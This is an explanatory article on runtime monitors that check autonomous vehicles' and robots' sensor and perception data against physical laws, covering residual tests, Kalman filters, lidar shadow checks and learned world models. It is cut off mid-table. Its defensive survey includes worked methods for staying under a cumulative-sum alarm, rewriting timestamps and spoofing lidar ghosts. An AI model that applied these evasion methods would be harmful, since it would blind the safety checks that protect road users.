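# Runtime monitors that check an AI system's inputs against physical laws, and how they should respond to discrepancies

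## What a physical consistency monitor checks and where it sits

A physical consistency monitor is a program that runs alongside a self-driving car, drone or robot in operation and raises an alarm when the incoming data could not all be true of one physical world. For example, a car's camera system might label the vehicle ahead on a motorway "person", which may be enough to make the car brake hard in fast traffic. An attacker can cause this error on purpose. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle, drove a second car behind it, and got a widely used object detector to report a person where there was only the vehicle. Anyone can spot the error without knowing how the attacker caused it, because the "person" is keeping pace with motorway traffic, which is faster than people can run.

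Finding the flaw takes one number that the camera does not supply. A camera on a moving car measures motion relative to that car. Let v_ego be the speed of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that carries the monitor) and v_rel the speed at which the object pulls away from it. On a straight road the object's speed over the ground is then

v_obj = v_ego + v_rel.

If the ego vehicle drives at 30 metres per second and the gap to the object stays constant, v_rel is zero and the object is also moving at 30 metres per second. That is too fast for a pedestrian, since the fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second. But if the ego vehicle is stopped at a red light, a similar box of steady size in the middle of the frame could be a real pedestrian waiting in front of the bonnet, so the check needs the ego speed. Man and colleagues found ego speed more useful to their checker, PercepGuard, than relative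 speed, which one can already infer from changes in the size of the box.

### The chain from sensor to controls

Cars, ground robots and drones process sensor data in much the same order, according to *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors supply raw readings. A detector finds objects in the readings and gives each one a label and a box. A tracker links an object's boxes from successive frames into a track, its sequence of positions, and a predictor extends each track into the near future. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, which the controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. In parallel, localization works out the vehicle's own position. The importance of each stage varies with the machine. A drone depends heavily on its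 inertial sensors and may run its innermost control loop 400 times a second, while a self-driving car needs to track other road users and predict their movements.

A monitor can tap this chain wherever one stage hands data to the next.

| Data at the tap | What a monitor can compare them with |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings | A forecast of the next reading |
| Detected object | The readings behind it, plausible sizes, other sensors |
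| Track | The speeds and accelerations that its label allows |
| Predicted trajectory | What such a vehicle or person can physically do |
| Planned path | The ego vehicle's own limits and traffic law |

Where the monitor reads its data matters because errors change as they move through the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues trace an attack in which someone fires laser pulses into a lidar so that it reports a nonexistent vehicle, or ghost. A ghost must appear very close to force hard braking directly, and attackers find it difficult to place one within five metres of a modern sensor. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. The tracker fills in the frames in which the attack failed, the predictor extends the track into the ego vehicle's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. A monitor at the detector could stop this early but would have only a frame or two of evidence,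 while one at the tracker can test the ghost's whole track but takes longer.

The chain is less distinct in some newer systems. An end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, and Zhang and colleagues leave such systems out of their review. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, says that competitors' growing reliance on end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but these systems do make monitoring harder, because a monitor can only test quantities that the system exposes. End-to-end training need not cause this difficulty. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts train together but which still outputs objects, their attributes and road elements,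 partly so that the company can validate its behaviour while the car drives.

### Alarms, and the two ways of getting them wrong

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a runtime monitor as one that periodically evaluates a running system and raises an alert when the system behaves undesirably. A physical consistency monitor responds to discrepancies between the chain's reported values and the check's expected values. Small discrepancies are normal because every measurement is noisy, so the monitor needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm. It can still err by raising an alarm over sound input (a false alarm) or by raising none over false input (a missed inconsistency). *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) expresses both errors as rates. The false positive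 rate is the share of valid inputs that the monitor rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of invalid inputs that it lets through.

A usable monitor needs more than a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for each monitored condition to also specify the assumption under test, the signal and how often it updates, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the car ahead, the assumption might be that anything labelled "pedestrian" moves at less than 12 metres per second, and the signal would be the track together with the ego speed. The deadline is less obvious, but an alarm that arrives after the car has begun an emergency stop is mostly useless. The monitor itself can also fail if its coverage is incomplete, its information is stale, its threshold is wrong, or it raises so many alerts that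 people stop paying attention to them.

### Three causes of a discrepancy

A discrepancy may come from a faulty sensor. Ferreira and colleagues mention cameras whose hardware defects shift pixels or add random noise. The sensor readings may also be good and the learned model wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a billboard with a picture of a car on it, which a perception system may mistake for a real car and manoeuvre to avoid. The remaining cause is deliberate deception, which can target either the sensor or the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spoofing and jamming, which corrupt the sensor's data, from adversarial inputs, which are subtle changes to an image or sound that make the model misclassify it.

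A discrepancy alone is not enough to determine which of these caused it. In the example of the pedestrian at 108 km/h, the detector may have mislabelled a car, with or without an attacker's involvement. But the label may also be right, if the ego vehicle is crawling behind a real pedestrian while its speed sensor is stuck at 108 km/h. In that case, a monitor that discarded the impossible object would discard a correct detection of a person.

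The distinction also matters for design, because a backup sensor helps when a camera breaks but does little when the model would misread the backup's images in the same way. Unlike a fault or a model error, an adaptive attacker, who knows how the monitor works, can deliberately shape false data to stay below its threshold. Good results against random faults are therefore little evidence of how the monitor will perform under attack.

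### Three sources of expectation

The firmest expectations come from hard physical limits. A solid object cannot jump ten metres between two frames or occupy the same space as another, and a car cannot brake harder than its tyres grip the road. These limits hold in every scene, including those no engineer thought of, but a monitor can still apply the wrong limit to a reported object. The limit of 12 metres per second in the example applies to a person on foot. A motorcyclist, or someone standing in the bed of a pickup truck, can move at motorway speed without breaking any law of physics. Man and colleagues remark that a stop sign should not be moving. That is nearly always right, but it is a rule about traffic rather than a law of physics, and North American school buses carry stop signs on folding arms.

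*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes a detailed physics-based check for neural networks that are accurate on average but can still report a vehicle heading that does not fit the radar echo. The check computes the echo that a vehicle with the reported position, size and heading should return, based on which edges face the radar, how strongly each reflects at that angle, and what frequency shifts the turning wheels add. It then compares where detections fall along the edges, how many there are, and how intense they are in the expected and measured echoes, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to move to become the other. On 1,192 real radar frames, correcting implausible headings in this way improved heading accuracy by about 19 percent over the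 network alone, but this result does not give a false alarm rate.

A monitor can also check whether independent sensors agree. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar provides three-dimensional geometry, cameras capture the colours of traffic lights and the text of signs, and radar measures velocity and works in rain, fog or dust. A car pictured on a billboard looks like a car but is flat, so camera and lidar disagree about it. These differences between sensors also cause disagreement in real scenes. In fog, radar may report a vehicle that the camera does not show, even though both sensors are working properly. Aslam and colleagues point out that with redundancy, the system must still determine which perception path is right, and they compare this problem to Byzantine failures, in which components fail arbitrarily and give conflicting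 answers. Ferreira and colleagues add that comparison with other sensors works mainly for tasks with a geometric component. Lidar can confirm an object's presence and size but is of little help in deciding what a sign means.

The third source is regularity learned from data. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a network that learns how objects of each class look and move. For every object, it computes two sets of class probabilities, one from appearance and one from motion, and measures the difference between them. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the class suggested by motion replaces the one suggested by appearance. The inputs are positions, velocities and accelerations, but the network learns how a car should move from the cars in its training data rather than from a conservation law.

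A vehicle usually goes roughly where it points, or at least follows behind whatever is towing it, but roads do produce exceptions. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a Waymo car struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle, partly in the next lane, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes the risk to software that may incorrectly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The pickup broke the usual regularity while obeying every physical law. A monitor built on that regularity would presumably have raised a false alarm about a real obstacle just when the car most needed to respond to it.

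### Neighbouring kinds of monitor

Physical checks are one of several kinds of monitor that engineers have built for learned perception. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort the monitors by what they observe. Input monitors examine the images or other data entering the network. Internal monitors examine the activity of its hidden layers; one method records the range of each neuron's values during training and flags any input that drives a neuron outside its range. Output monitors examine the predictions. They judge that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones, internal monitors give more insight but often need a lot of computing power, and output monitors are simple but limited because networks give wrong answers with high confidence.

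Most physical consistency checks are output monitors in this scheme. Ferreira and colleagues also classify consistency checks this way, but they put comparison with other sensors in a separate category. The complaint about confidence applies much less to physical consistency checks than to other output monitors, since a pedestrian moving at 108 km/h is impossible whatever the detector's confidence.

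Physical consistency monitors also differ from detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which test whether an input resembles the training data. A photograph of a pedestrian on a screen may closely resemble the training data even though its motion is impossible, while an overturned truck is rare in the data but physically possible. Ferreira and colleagues make the related criticism that the field is preoccupied with unfamiliar data, even though some of it is harmless and models also fail on familiar data. Aslam and colleagues run both kinds of monitor side by side, using a function monitor to compare the outputs of several perception models and an anomaly monitor to look for objects outside the training data.

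Monitors that check the vehicle's own plan are easier to confuse with physical consistency monitors because they also use physics. Waymo's 2026 account describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physics-based constraints and traffic laws. This layer checks what the car is about to do, so if perception has reported a pedestrian who does not exist, a plan to stop hard can still pass because the brakes can carry it out. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors have the same gap, since they check the system's decisions and often assume the perceived scene is correct.

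### Two limits of principle

A falsehood that is physically possible passes. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave this a precise form for systems that linear equations describe, such as simplified models of power grids and water networks. Let y be the stream of measurements, x₀ the true starting state and u the attacker's interference. No monitor of the measurements can detect the attack if some other starting state x₁ exists for which

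y(x₀, u, t) = y(x₁, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is what the sensors report under attack, and the right side is what they would report in an undisturbed system that started in a different state. When the two are equal, no monitor can detect the attack from the sensor data. The paper includes a worked example in which an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a model network. It also shows that undetectable false measurements are easy to design against a monitor that treats each moment separately, but much harder against one that relates measurements across time. Injecting test signals into the system gives the monitor no further advantage if the attacker knows everything about the system.

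The same reasoning applies to road scenes, even though they are not linear systems, and experiments support it. PercepGuard missed two false pedestrians in Man and colleagues' road tests because both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a reasonable speed for someone on foot. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), an attack that shifted objects' bounding boxes only slightly evaded PercepGuard almost every time. A monitor can still make attacks harder. To pass off a fast car as a pedestrian, the attacker would also have to falsify the speed sensor's readings, which Man and colleagues note requires equipment within a few centimetres of the victim's vehicle.

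The other limit is that the monitor cannot test objects that perception never reported. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, there is no label, box or track whose speed or size the monitor could check. The monitor can detect a problem when an object appears in several frames and then vanishes, because solid objects do not vanish and the earlier track gives the monitor reason to expect it. Detecting an object that was missed from the start requires evidence from elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that runs the same kind of detector on a second camera and treats an object found in only one of two similar images as a possible miss in the other. Schotschneider and colleagues cite a monitor that infers missed objects from activity inside a lidar detector, which is not a physical check.

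## Predicting the next reading and measuring the discrepancy

The test that flags a pedestrian moving at motorway speed depends on the vehicle's own measured speed, so a stuck speed sensor can make a real pedestrian look impossible. A monitor therefore also has to test the sensors that describe the vehicle itself. On a car these are mainly the GPS receiver, the wheel-speed sensors and the inertial unit, which combines accelerometers, gyroscopes (which measure how fast the vehicle turns) and often a magnetometer that acts as a compass. Their readings constrain one another, since wheel speed and heading roughly determine the next GPS position, while speed and steering angle roughly determine what the gyroscope should report. Akowuah and Kong, who surveyed such attack detectors for autonomous vehicles, call this kind of property a physical invariant, meaning that it always holds because the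 vehicle's state evolves according to physical laws.

### From a prediction to a residual

Engineers usually write the link between one moment and the next as a state-space model:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state (the quantities that describe the vehicle's motion), u is the input, such as a throttle or steering command, and y is the sensor readings. The matrix A carries the state forward by one step, B adds the effect of the input, and C picks out the part of the state that the sensors measure.

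Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, give a small example with steps of 0.1 seconds. The state consists of position p and speed v, the input is acceleration a, and the only sensor measures position. Ignoring friction and drag, the model is

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 a(k)

so A has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, 0.1), and C is the row (1, 0). Suppose a car at position zero is moving at 20 metres per second and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. The model puts it at 2.0 metres one step later, moving at 20.1 metres per second. If the GPS receiver then reports 2.9 metres, the residual is

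r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k) = 2.9 − 2.0 = 0.9 metres,

where ŷ is the predicted reading.

A monitor without access to the commands can still predict the next reading as a weighted sum of the last few. But sudden braking will look like a fault, because it can't be predicted from the earlier readings. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, compared models with and without commands on industrial systems and found that those using commands as well as readings detect attacks better. In their simplest example, the level in a water tank should rise after a controller opens the intake valve. If it doesn't, the valve, the sensor or the controller has a problem.

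### Scaling the residual by its uncertainty

Whether 0.9 metres is a large residual depends on how accurate the prediction and the sensor are. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for combining the two, maintains a running estimate of this uncertainty. At each step it first predicts the state and increases the state's variance, P, because no model is perfect. It then corrects the prediction with the new reading, whose noise has variance R. With a single measured quantity, the correction is

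new estimate = prediction + K r, with K = P / (P + R).

The factor K is the Kalman gain. If the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, K is close to 1 and the filter mostly follows the sensor. If the sensor is much less certain than the prediction, K is close to 0 and the filter mostly keeps its prediction.

The same variances tell the monitor how large a residual to expect. Let the predicted position have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and the GPS reading one of 0.3 metres. The residual's variance is then 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The chi-squared test divides the squared residual by this variance:

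q = r² / (P + R) = 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.24.

If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. So a residual of 0.9 metres is somewhat unusual here but no cause for alarm. If the GPS standard deviation were 3 metres, as it might be between tall buildings, q would fall below 0.1. With several measured quantities, r becomes a vector and P + R becomes the residual's covariance matrix V, giving q = rᵀV⁻¹r. This version also accounts for errors that normally occur together.

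The test's accuracy depends on the variances the engineers give it. If R is too large, the filter treats real faults as noise, and if it is too small, ordinary noise sets off alarms. In *AVMON*, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024) tuned the noise covariances to recorded measurements instead of setting them by hand. They used a genetic algorithm, which combines and selects candidate settings over many rounds.

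### Adding up small discrepancies

A stateless test raises the alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. It reacts at once to a large jump but ignores a smaller error however long it lasts. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum, which starts at S(0) = 0 and follows the rule

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d).

At each step, the monitor adds the size of the residual to a running sum S and subtracts an allowance d for normal noise. When S exceeds a threshold t, the monitor raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

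For example, suppose a monitor takes ten readings per second, with d = 0.5 metres and t = 2 metres. The prediction uses only wheel speed and the inertial unit, and a false GPS signal keeps the residual at 0.9 metres. Each reading adds 0.4 metres to S, which goes 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4. The fifth value only equals the threshold, so the sixth raises the alarm, about half a second after the first false reading. A stateless test with a threshold of 1.5 metres never fires, because the residual stays at 0.9 metres.

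| Steady error | Stateless test, threshold 1.5 m | Cumulative sum, d = 0.5 m, t = 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Never | Never |
| 0.6 m | Never | 21st reading |
| 0.9 m | Never | 6th reading |
| 1.6 m | 1st reading | 2nd reading |
| 3.0 m | 1st reading | 1st reading |

The stateless test is slightly faster for an error of 1.6 metres, but stateful tests do better overall in Urbina and colleagues' experiments. Neither test catches an error of 0.4 metres, because the allowance cancels any steady error below d. Lowering d would catch smaller errors but make false alarms more likely. The sum uses the absolute value of the residual, so errors of +0.6 and −0.6 metres add up instead of cancelling, and a GPS receiver that becomes noisier can also trigger the alarm. Urbina and colleagues therefore choose d so that |r| − d is negative on average in normal operation.

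An adaptive attacker can exploit this allowance. Quinonez and colleagues work out the largest false signal that never triggers the cumulative sum. With the numbers above, the attacker can shift the first GPS reading by 2.5 metres, which brings S to exactly 2 metres, and then keep each later reading 0.5 metres from its prediction. If the prediction came from a Kalman filter that corrects itself with the false GPS readings, at the gain of 0.64 from the earlier example, each later reading would move the estimated position another 0.32 metres, or 3.2 metres every second, without triggering an alarm. A more accurate model leaves smaller residuals in normal operation, so the engineer can set d and t lower, which limits the attacker to smaller false signals.

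### Fitted models and equations of motion

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted the matrices of a state-space model to recorded trips and called the resulting models control invariants. The input is the target that the autopilot sets, such as a roll angle (sideways tilt), and the output is the angle the vehicle should reach, so the model covers the control software as well as the airframe. The fit settled after about five missions. The team applied the method to eleven combinations of vehicle and control program, some using real drones and a rover and others simulated.

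Their monitor accumulates squared errors over a fixed window. They chose its length using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one time series to best match another. They set the window to the largest time shift between model and vehicle, and the threshold to the largest error in normal training missions. For the roll angle of one commercial quadcopter, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91. Since the code averages squared errors, 91 apparently corresponds to a sustained error of nine or ten degrees.

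Within a window, the model runs on its own predictions, so false readings cannot shift its estimates as they can a Kalman filter's. But if the window ends without an alarm, the monitor clears the accumulated error and restarts the model from whatever state the sensors report. If an attacker stays below the threshold in each window, the error they have accumulated is therefore cleared every few seconds.

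Choi and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle, and their monitor caught every attack, on average 0.2 seconds after it began. Twenty clean missions on one vehicle are compatible with a false alarm in about one mission in seven. The team also assumed that the attacker lacks at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings or its current commands. The models were highly specific, and one fitted to a drone running one autopilot program mispredicted the same drone running another. By Akowuah and Kong's definition, these models are hardly invariants, because a software update can change them without any change in physics.

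Quinonez and colleagues started from known equations of motion and used recorded data only to fit constants such as mass, moments of inertia and thrust. A quadcopter needs twelve equations. For a car they used the bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel. Let δ be the steering angle, v the speed, and l_f and l_r the distances from the car's centre of mass to the front and rear axles. Then

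β = arctan( l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r) )

turn rate = (v / l_r) sin β

where β is the angle between the way the car points and the way its centre moves. With both distances at 1.4 metres, a speed of 10 metres per second and a steering angle of 5 degrees, the gyroscope should report about 18 degrees per second. A reading near zero would point to a false signal, or to ice, because the equations assume that the tyres do not slide sideways.

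Since these equations are not linear, the monitor uses an extended Kalman filter, which makes a linear approximation at each step. When a drone's gyroscope signal was falsified, this model and a cumulative sum test detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2 percent. The detector of Choi and colleagues, which uses a linear model and a three-second window, had a false alarm rate of about 40 percent at a similar detection rate. The two detectors differ in both model and test, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. When the attacker falsified the altitude for 20 seconds while staying below each detector's alarm threshold, the drone with the linear detector crashed, while the drone with SAVIOR drifted slightly in altitude and recovered after the attack ended.

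Correct equations can still omit something that affects the vehicle. In simulation, a wind gust pushed the drone, the controller compensated, and SAVIOR raised a false alarm because its model didn't include wind. Adding a simulated wind sensor to the drone and a wind term to the equations eliminated the false alarm. Abdo and colleagues use machine learning to account for such omissions. Their monitor also starts from an extended Kalman filter, whose straight-line approximations become inaccurate in sharp turns and sudden stops, and adds a small neural network that predicts the filter's remaining error. The network can learn regular effects that are missing from the equations. But if it were trained on trips with a slowly drifting sensor, it would presumably learn to predict the drift as well, and the monitor would miss it.

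### Learned world models

Engineers lack usable equations for some machines. For example, a robot that pulls on soft tissue changes the scene it observes, mainly through a camera, and the tissue's shape and stiffness vary from case to case. Engineers can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from past observations and the robot's actions.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, built for a surgical research robot that had learned from human demonstrations to do tasks like picking up a needle. An image network first compresses each camera frame into a compact code. The world model then learns which codes are likely after the next four commanded actions, given those actions and the codes of four past frames. It trains only on successful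 demonstrations.

The choice of discrepancy measure mattered a great deal. Prediction error, the distance between the predicted code and the observed one, can penalise normal movement, because a needle can move in several acceptable ways and one prediction can match only one of them. Huang and colleagues instead use a model that learns to turn random noise into plausible codes through a continuous flow. They run the flow backwards from the code of the observed frame. A normal frame leads back to ordinary noise, while an abnormal one ends up far from the centre of the noise distribution. The score is the squared distance from that centre. It plays much the same role as q in the chi-squared test, with a learned distribution in place of a Gaussian one.

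The alarm threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs of the robot. If a new successful run resembles those 19, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them and causing a false alarm. The team tested the detector on 320 failed and 80 successful runs, covering four tasks and 20 kinds of failure, partly in simulation.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
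| Backward-flow score, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Same, without the commanded actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Plain prediction error, wrist camera | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Backward-flow score, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |

The same world model caught most failures or missed most of them, depending on how the detector scored the discrepancy. The choice of camera mattered almost as much, because many failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows close up. The mean delay was 0.98 seconds, which may be acceptable for a slow manipulator, but a car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres in that time. The failures were of the task as a whole, including dropped needles and disturbed tissue, and only some involved false sensor data.

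*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the Kalman approach. Its world model uses camera images of a robotic crane to predict the crane's next state, with a standard deviation for each quantity. The monitor divides the prediction error by that standard deviation, then uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales by covariance just as q does, to measure how far the result lies from normal operation. The model trained entirely in a physics simulator, with motor strengths varied between 50 and 150 percent of normal so that it could also learn to estimate them. In 240 real runs, 160 of which contained a collision or a weakened motor, AWARE beat the best alternative by 26 percent when the crane's position came from noisy cameras. With precise motion capture and direct readings from the controls, the advantage was only 3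 percent.

### What is lost when the physics is learned

An engineer can interpret a residual of 0.9 metres and trace it to a particular equation and sensor, whereas a distance in a neural network's internal code has no units. Quinonez and colleagues object to neural networks partly because an alarm from one gives little idea of what went wrong. They also point out that a network may learn motions that the real drone cannot perform, in which case false readings that imitate those motions would pass. Similarly, *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that when a system uses a world model to judge safety, errors in the model can make the system most confident where it is unsafe.

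Learned predictions are also less reliable when the preceding frames are already abnormal. The detector of Huang and colleagues checks whether the latest frame follows normally from the previous four, and they suggest that an abnormal frame may score as normal if the frames before it were abnormal too. Their false alarm guarantee also holds only while future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. Equations of motion are valid only under certain conditions too, but an engineer can usually state these in advance, such as the condition that the tyres do not slide.

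A learned monitor may also fail to distinguish camera faults from steering faults. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small self-driving model car separate scores for unusual images and unusual motion, then tested it with darkness, blur, biased steering and processing delays. In this test, the image score caught most of the steering and delay faults, even though these begin outside the camera, because they soon carried the car to places where the view was unfamiliar. The alarm therefore comes only after the car has left its normal path, and a high image score is not enough to tell whether the camera is at fault. The motion score remained useful as a direct sign of control faults.

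These are reasons to use equations where good ones exist, such as for a car's position, speed and rate of turn. Learned models are easier to justify for camera images, which often can't be predicted any other way.

### Clocks and coordinate frames

These comparisons work only if the readings refer to the same directions and the same moment. GPS reports latitude and longitude, so Quinonez and colleagues and Abdo and colleagues both convert these into metres on a flat map. An accelerometer measures along the vehicle's axes, which tilt with the vehicle. When a car is parked facing up or down a 5-degree slope, gravity makes its accelerometer register about 0.85 metres per second squared along the car's length. A monitor that treated this as real acceleration would calculate after ten seconds that the car was moving at 8.5 metres per second. The monitor has to work out the tilt, rotate the measurement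 into the map's axes and remove gravity before it computes a residual.

Timing errors are harder to see because every reading is correct. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the monitor does not correct for a 30-millisecond delay in the GPS readings, each position will be 0.9 metres behind the car. This equals the steady error in the worked example, so the cumulative sum would raise a false alarm on the sixth reading even though every sensor works. At walking pace, the same delay would produce a residual of about 4 centimetres, which nobody would notice.

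Delays can also damage the perception that a monitor is supposed to check. Many self-driving systems fuse camera images with lidar scans. In *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) report from their earlier experiments that a delay of one lidar frame can cut average precision, a standard measure of object detection, by more than 88 percent. ROS 2, widely used software for passing messages between a robot's components, commonly pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, if the difference is within a set tolerance. An attacker who can rewrite timestamps can make an old scan look current, so the mismatched pair passes the tolerance check without any change to the sensor readings.

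Shahriar and colleagues therefore ignore the timestamps and compare content. Their detector, AION, converts recent images and scans into a shared representation in which views of the same moment are similar, then compares every image in a short history with every scan. When the streams are aligned, the first image best matches the first scan, the second matches the second, and so on, so the best matches lie along the diagonal of the resulting grid. A delay in one stream shifts them off the diagonal. AION finds the best path through the grid with dynamic time warping, the method that Choi and colleagues used to set their window, and treats a low total similarity along that path as a sign of misalignment.

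On two public driving datasets with artificially shifted frames, AION achieved an AUROC of about 0.95 when only the camera or only the lidar was mistimed, and about 0.92 for most attacks on both. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance, and it does not give the detection rate at any particular threshold. Comparing the two streams cannot reveal a delay that affects the camera and lidar equally, because they still match each other. The car's motion sensors can help if their clocks are accurate, because in a bend the delayed images show the car turning after the gyroscope has registered the turn.

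## Testing detected objects against geometry and motion

Once a monitor has checked the car's own speed, position and clocks, it can use them to test the objects that perception reports. It can detect some impossible reports from a single frame, such as a solid car that laser beams pass through. It can detect others only over time, such as an object that appears from nowhere or moves in a way that an object of its type could not. Most of the lidar tests date from 2020 to 2023, and the best-known camera tests from 2023 and 2024. Later researchers have made the camera tests faster, but have also measured higher error rates than the tests' designers did.

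### Blocked beams and shadows

A lidar fires pulses in known directions and times the echo of each. An echo from 30 metres away shows that there is a surface at that distance and nothing solid between it and the lidar. The space behind the surface remains unknown because the beam didn't reach it.

Lidar detectors can overlook evidence from the beams that a space is empty. A car half hidden behind another returns only a few points, so a detector has to learn that a few points can indicate a car. It may then accept the same few points on an open road, where nothing could be hiding the rest of the car. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this weakness to make detectors report vehicles that don't exist, and they found no open-source driving software that checked for this kind of error.

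Their own check, CARLO, divides the scene into free space, which beams have crossed, and occluded space, which lies behind the points they hit. For each detected box it computes

f = free volume inside the box / total volume of the box.

A real car stops most beams at its near side, so most of its box is occluded and f stays below some upper bound. A ghost made of a few false points does not stop the other beams. If 300 beams cross the box and an attacker has falsified 60, the other 240 continue to the road or buildings behind it, so most of the box counts as free. CARLO has a separate test for beams that penetrate the supposed object.

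These tests work only if the attacker leaves the other beams alone. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) covers cars that share their lidar scans, where an attacker can send an entirely fabricated scan. When the fabricated scan let no beam pass through the false object, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Someone firing a laser at a real sensor would have to falsify nearly every beam that crosses the box to get the same effect, which is much harder than editing a file.

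A solid object also leaves an empty patch on the ground behind it, where no beam can land. Let the lidar sit at height H, and let the top of an object of height h be at distance d. On flat ground the shadow then ends at distance

d × H / (H − h).

When a lidar is mounted 2 metres above the ground, a 0.7-metre traffic cone 20 metres away casts a shadow that ends about 31 metres from the lidar. The shadow of a 1.5-metre car at the same distance ends at 80 metres, and that of an object as tall as the lidar never ends. At long range, the beams strike the ground so far apart that an empty patch is only weak evidence of a shadow.

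*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a monitor that traces rays from the lidar past each detected object, calculates where its shadow should be, and analyses any points inside it. The monitor flattens the scene into a view from above, which keeps the data compact but can make points from a tall object behind the detected one appear inside the shadow. An attacker can also add false points to a real vehicle's shadow so that the vehicle looks like a ghost, an object that isn't there. Shadow-Catcher therefore passes every object whose shadow fails the check to a second classifier, which labels it as either a ghost or a real object with a contaminated shadow. If the car ignores ghosts, this classification matters more than the alarm itself, because labelling a real obstacle as a ghost would make the car ignore it.

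The same geometry can reveal objects that the detector has missed. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, searched the lidar scan for empty regions and then located the obstacle causing each one. They report matching these regions to objects with high accuracy and estimating the obstacle's distance precisely. Most monitors can only test objects that perception has reported, but this one can find an obstacle without a prior detection. Standing water and very dark surfaces also return little laser light, so some empty regions will have no obstacle in front of them.

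### Points that persist from scan to scan

A single scan cannot show whether an object was there a moment ago. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) criticised earlier defences for discarding information about objects over time, and proposed motion as a further invariant for objects in lidar data. A real car was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago, and its earlier positions should lead to its present one.

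*ADoPT* (2023) applies the idea to lidar points before any detector has grouped them into objects. The method shifts the points from earlier scans to where they should appear now and merges them with the new scan. It then groups neighbouring points into clusters with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that grows each cluster outward from a starting point. The method removes clusters that contain points from earlier scans, since those objects have been seen before, and in a normal scan nothing should remain. In one example, the merged scan had 53 clusters, and only a fake car remained after this step.

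DBSCAN needs settings for the minimum number of points in a cluster and the maximum distance between neighbours. In *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, the appendix to ADoPT, Cho and colleagues found that the best values depend on how densely the attacker packs the false points.

| False points | Minimum points | Maximum distance | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
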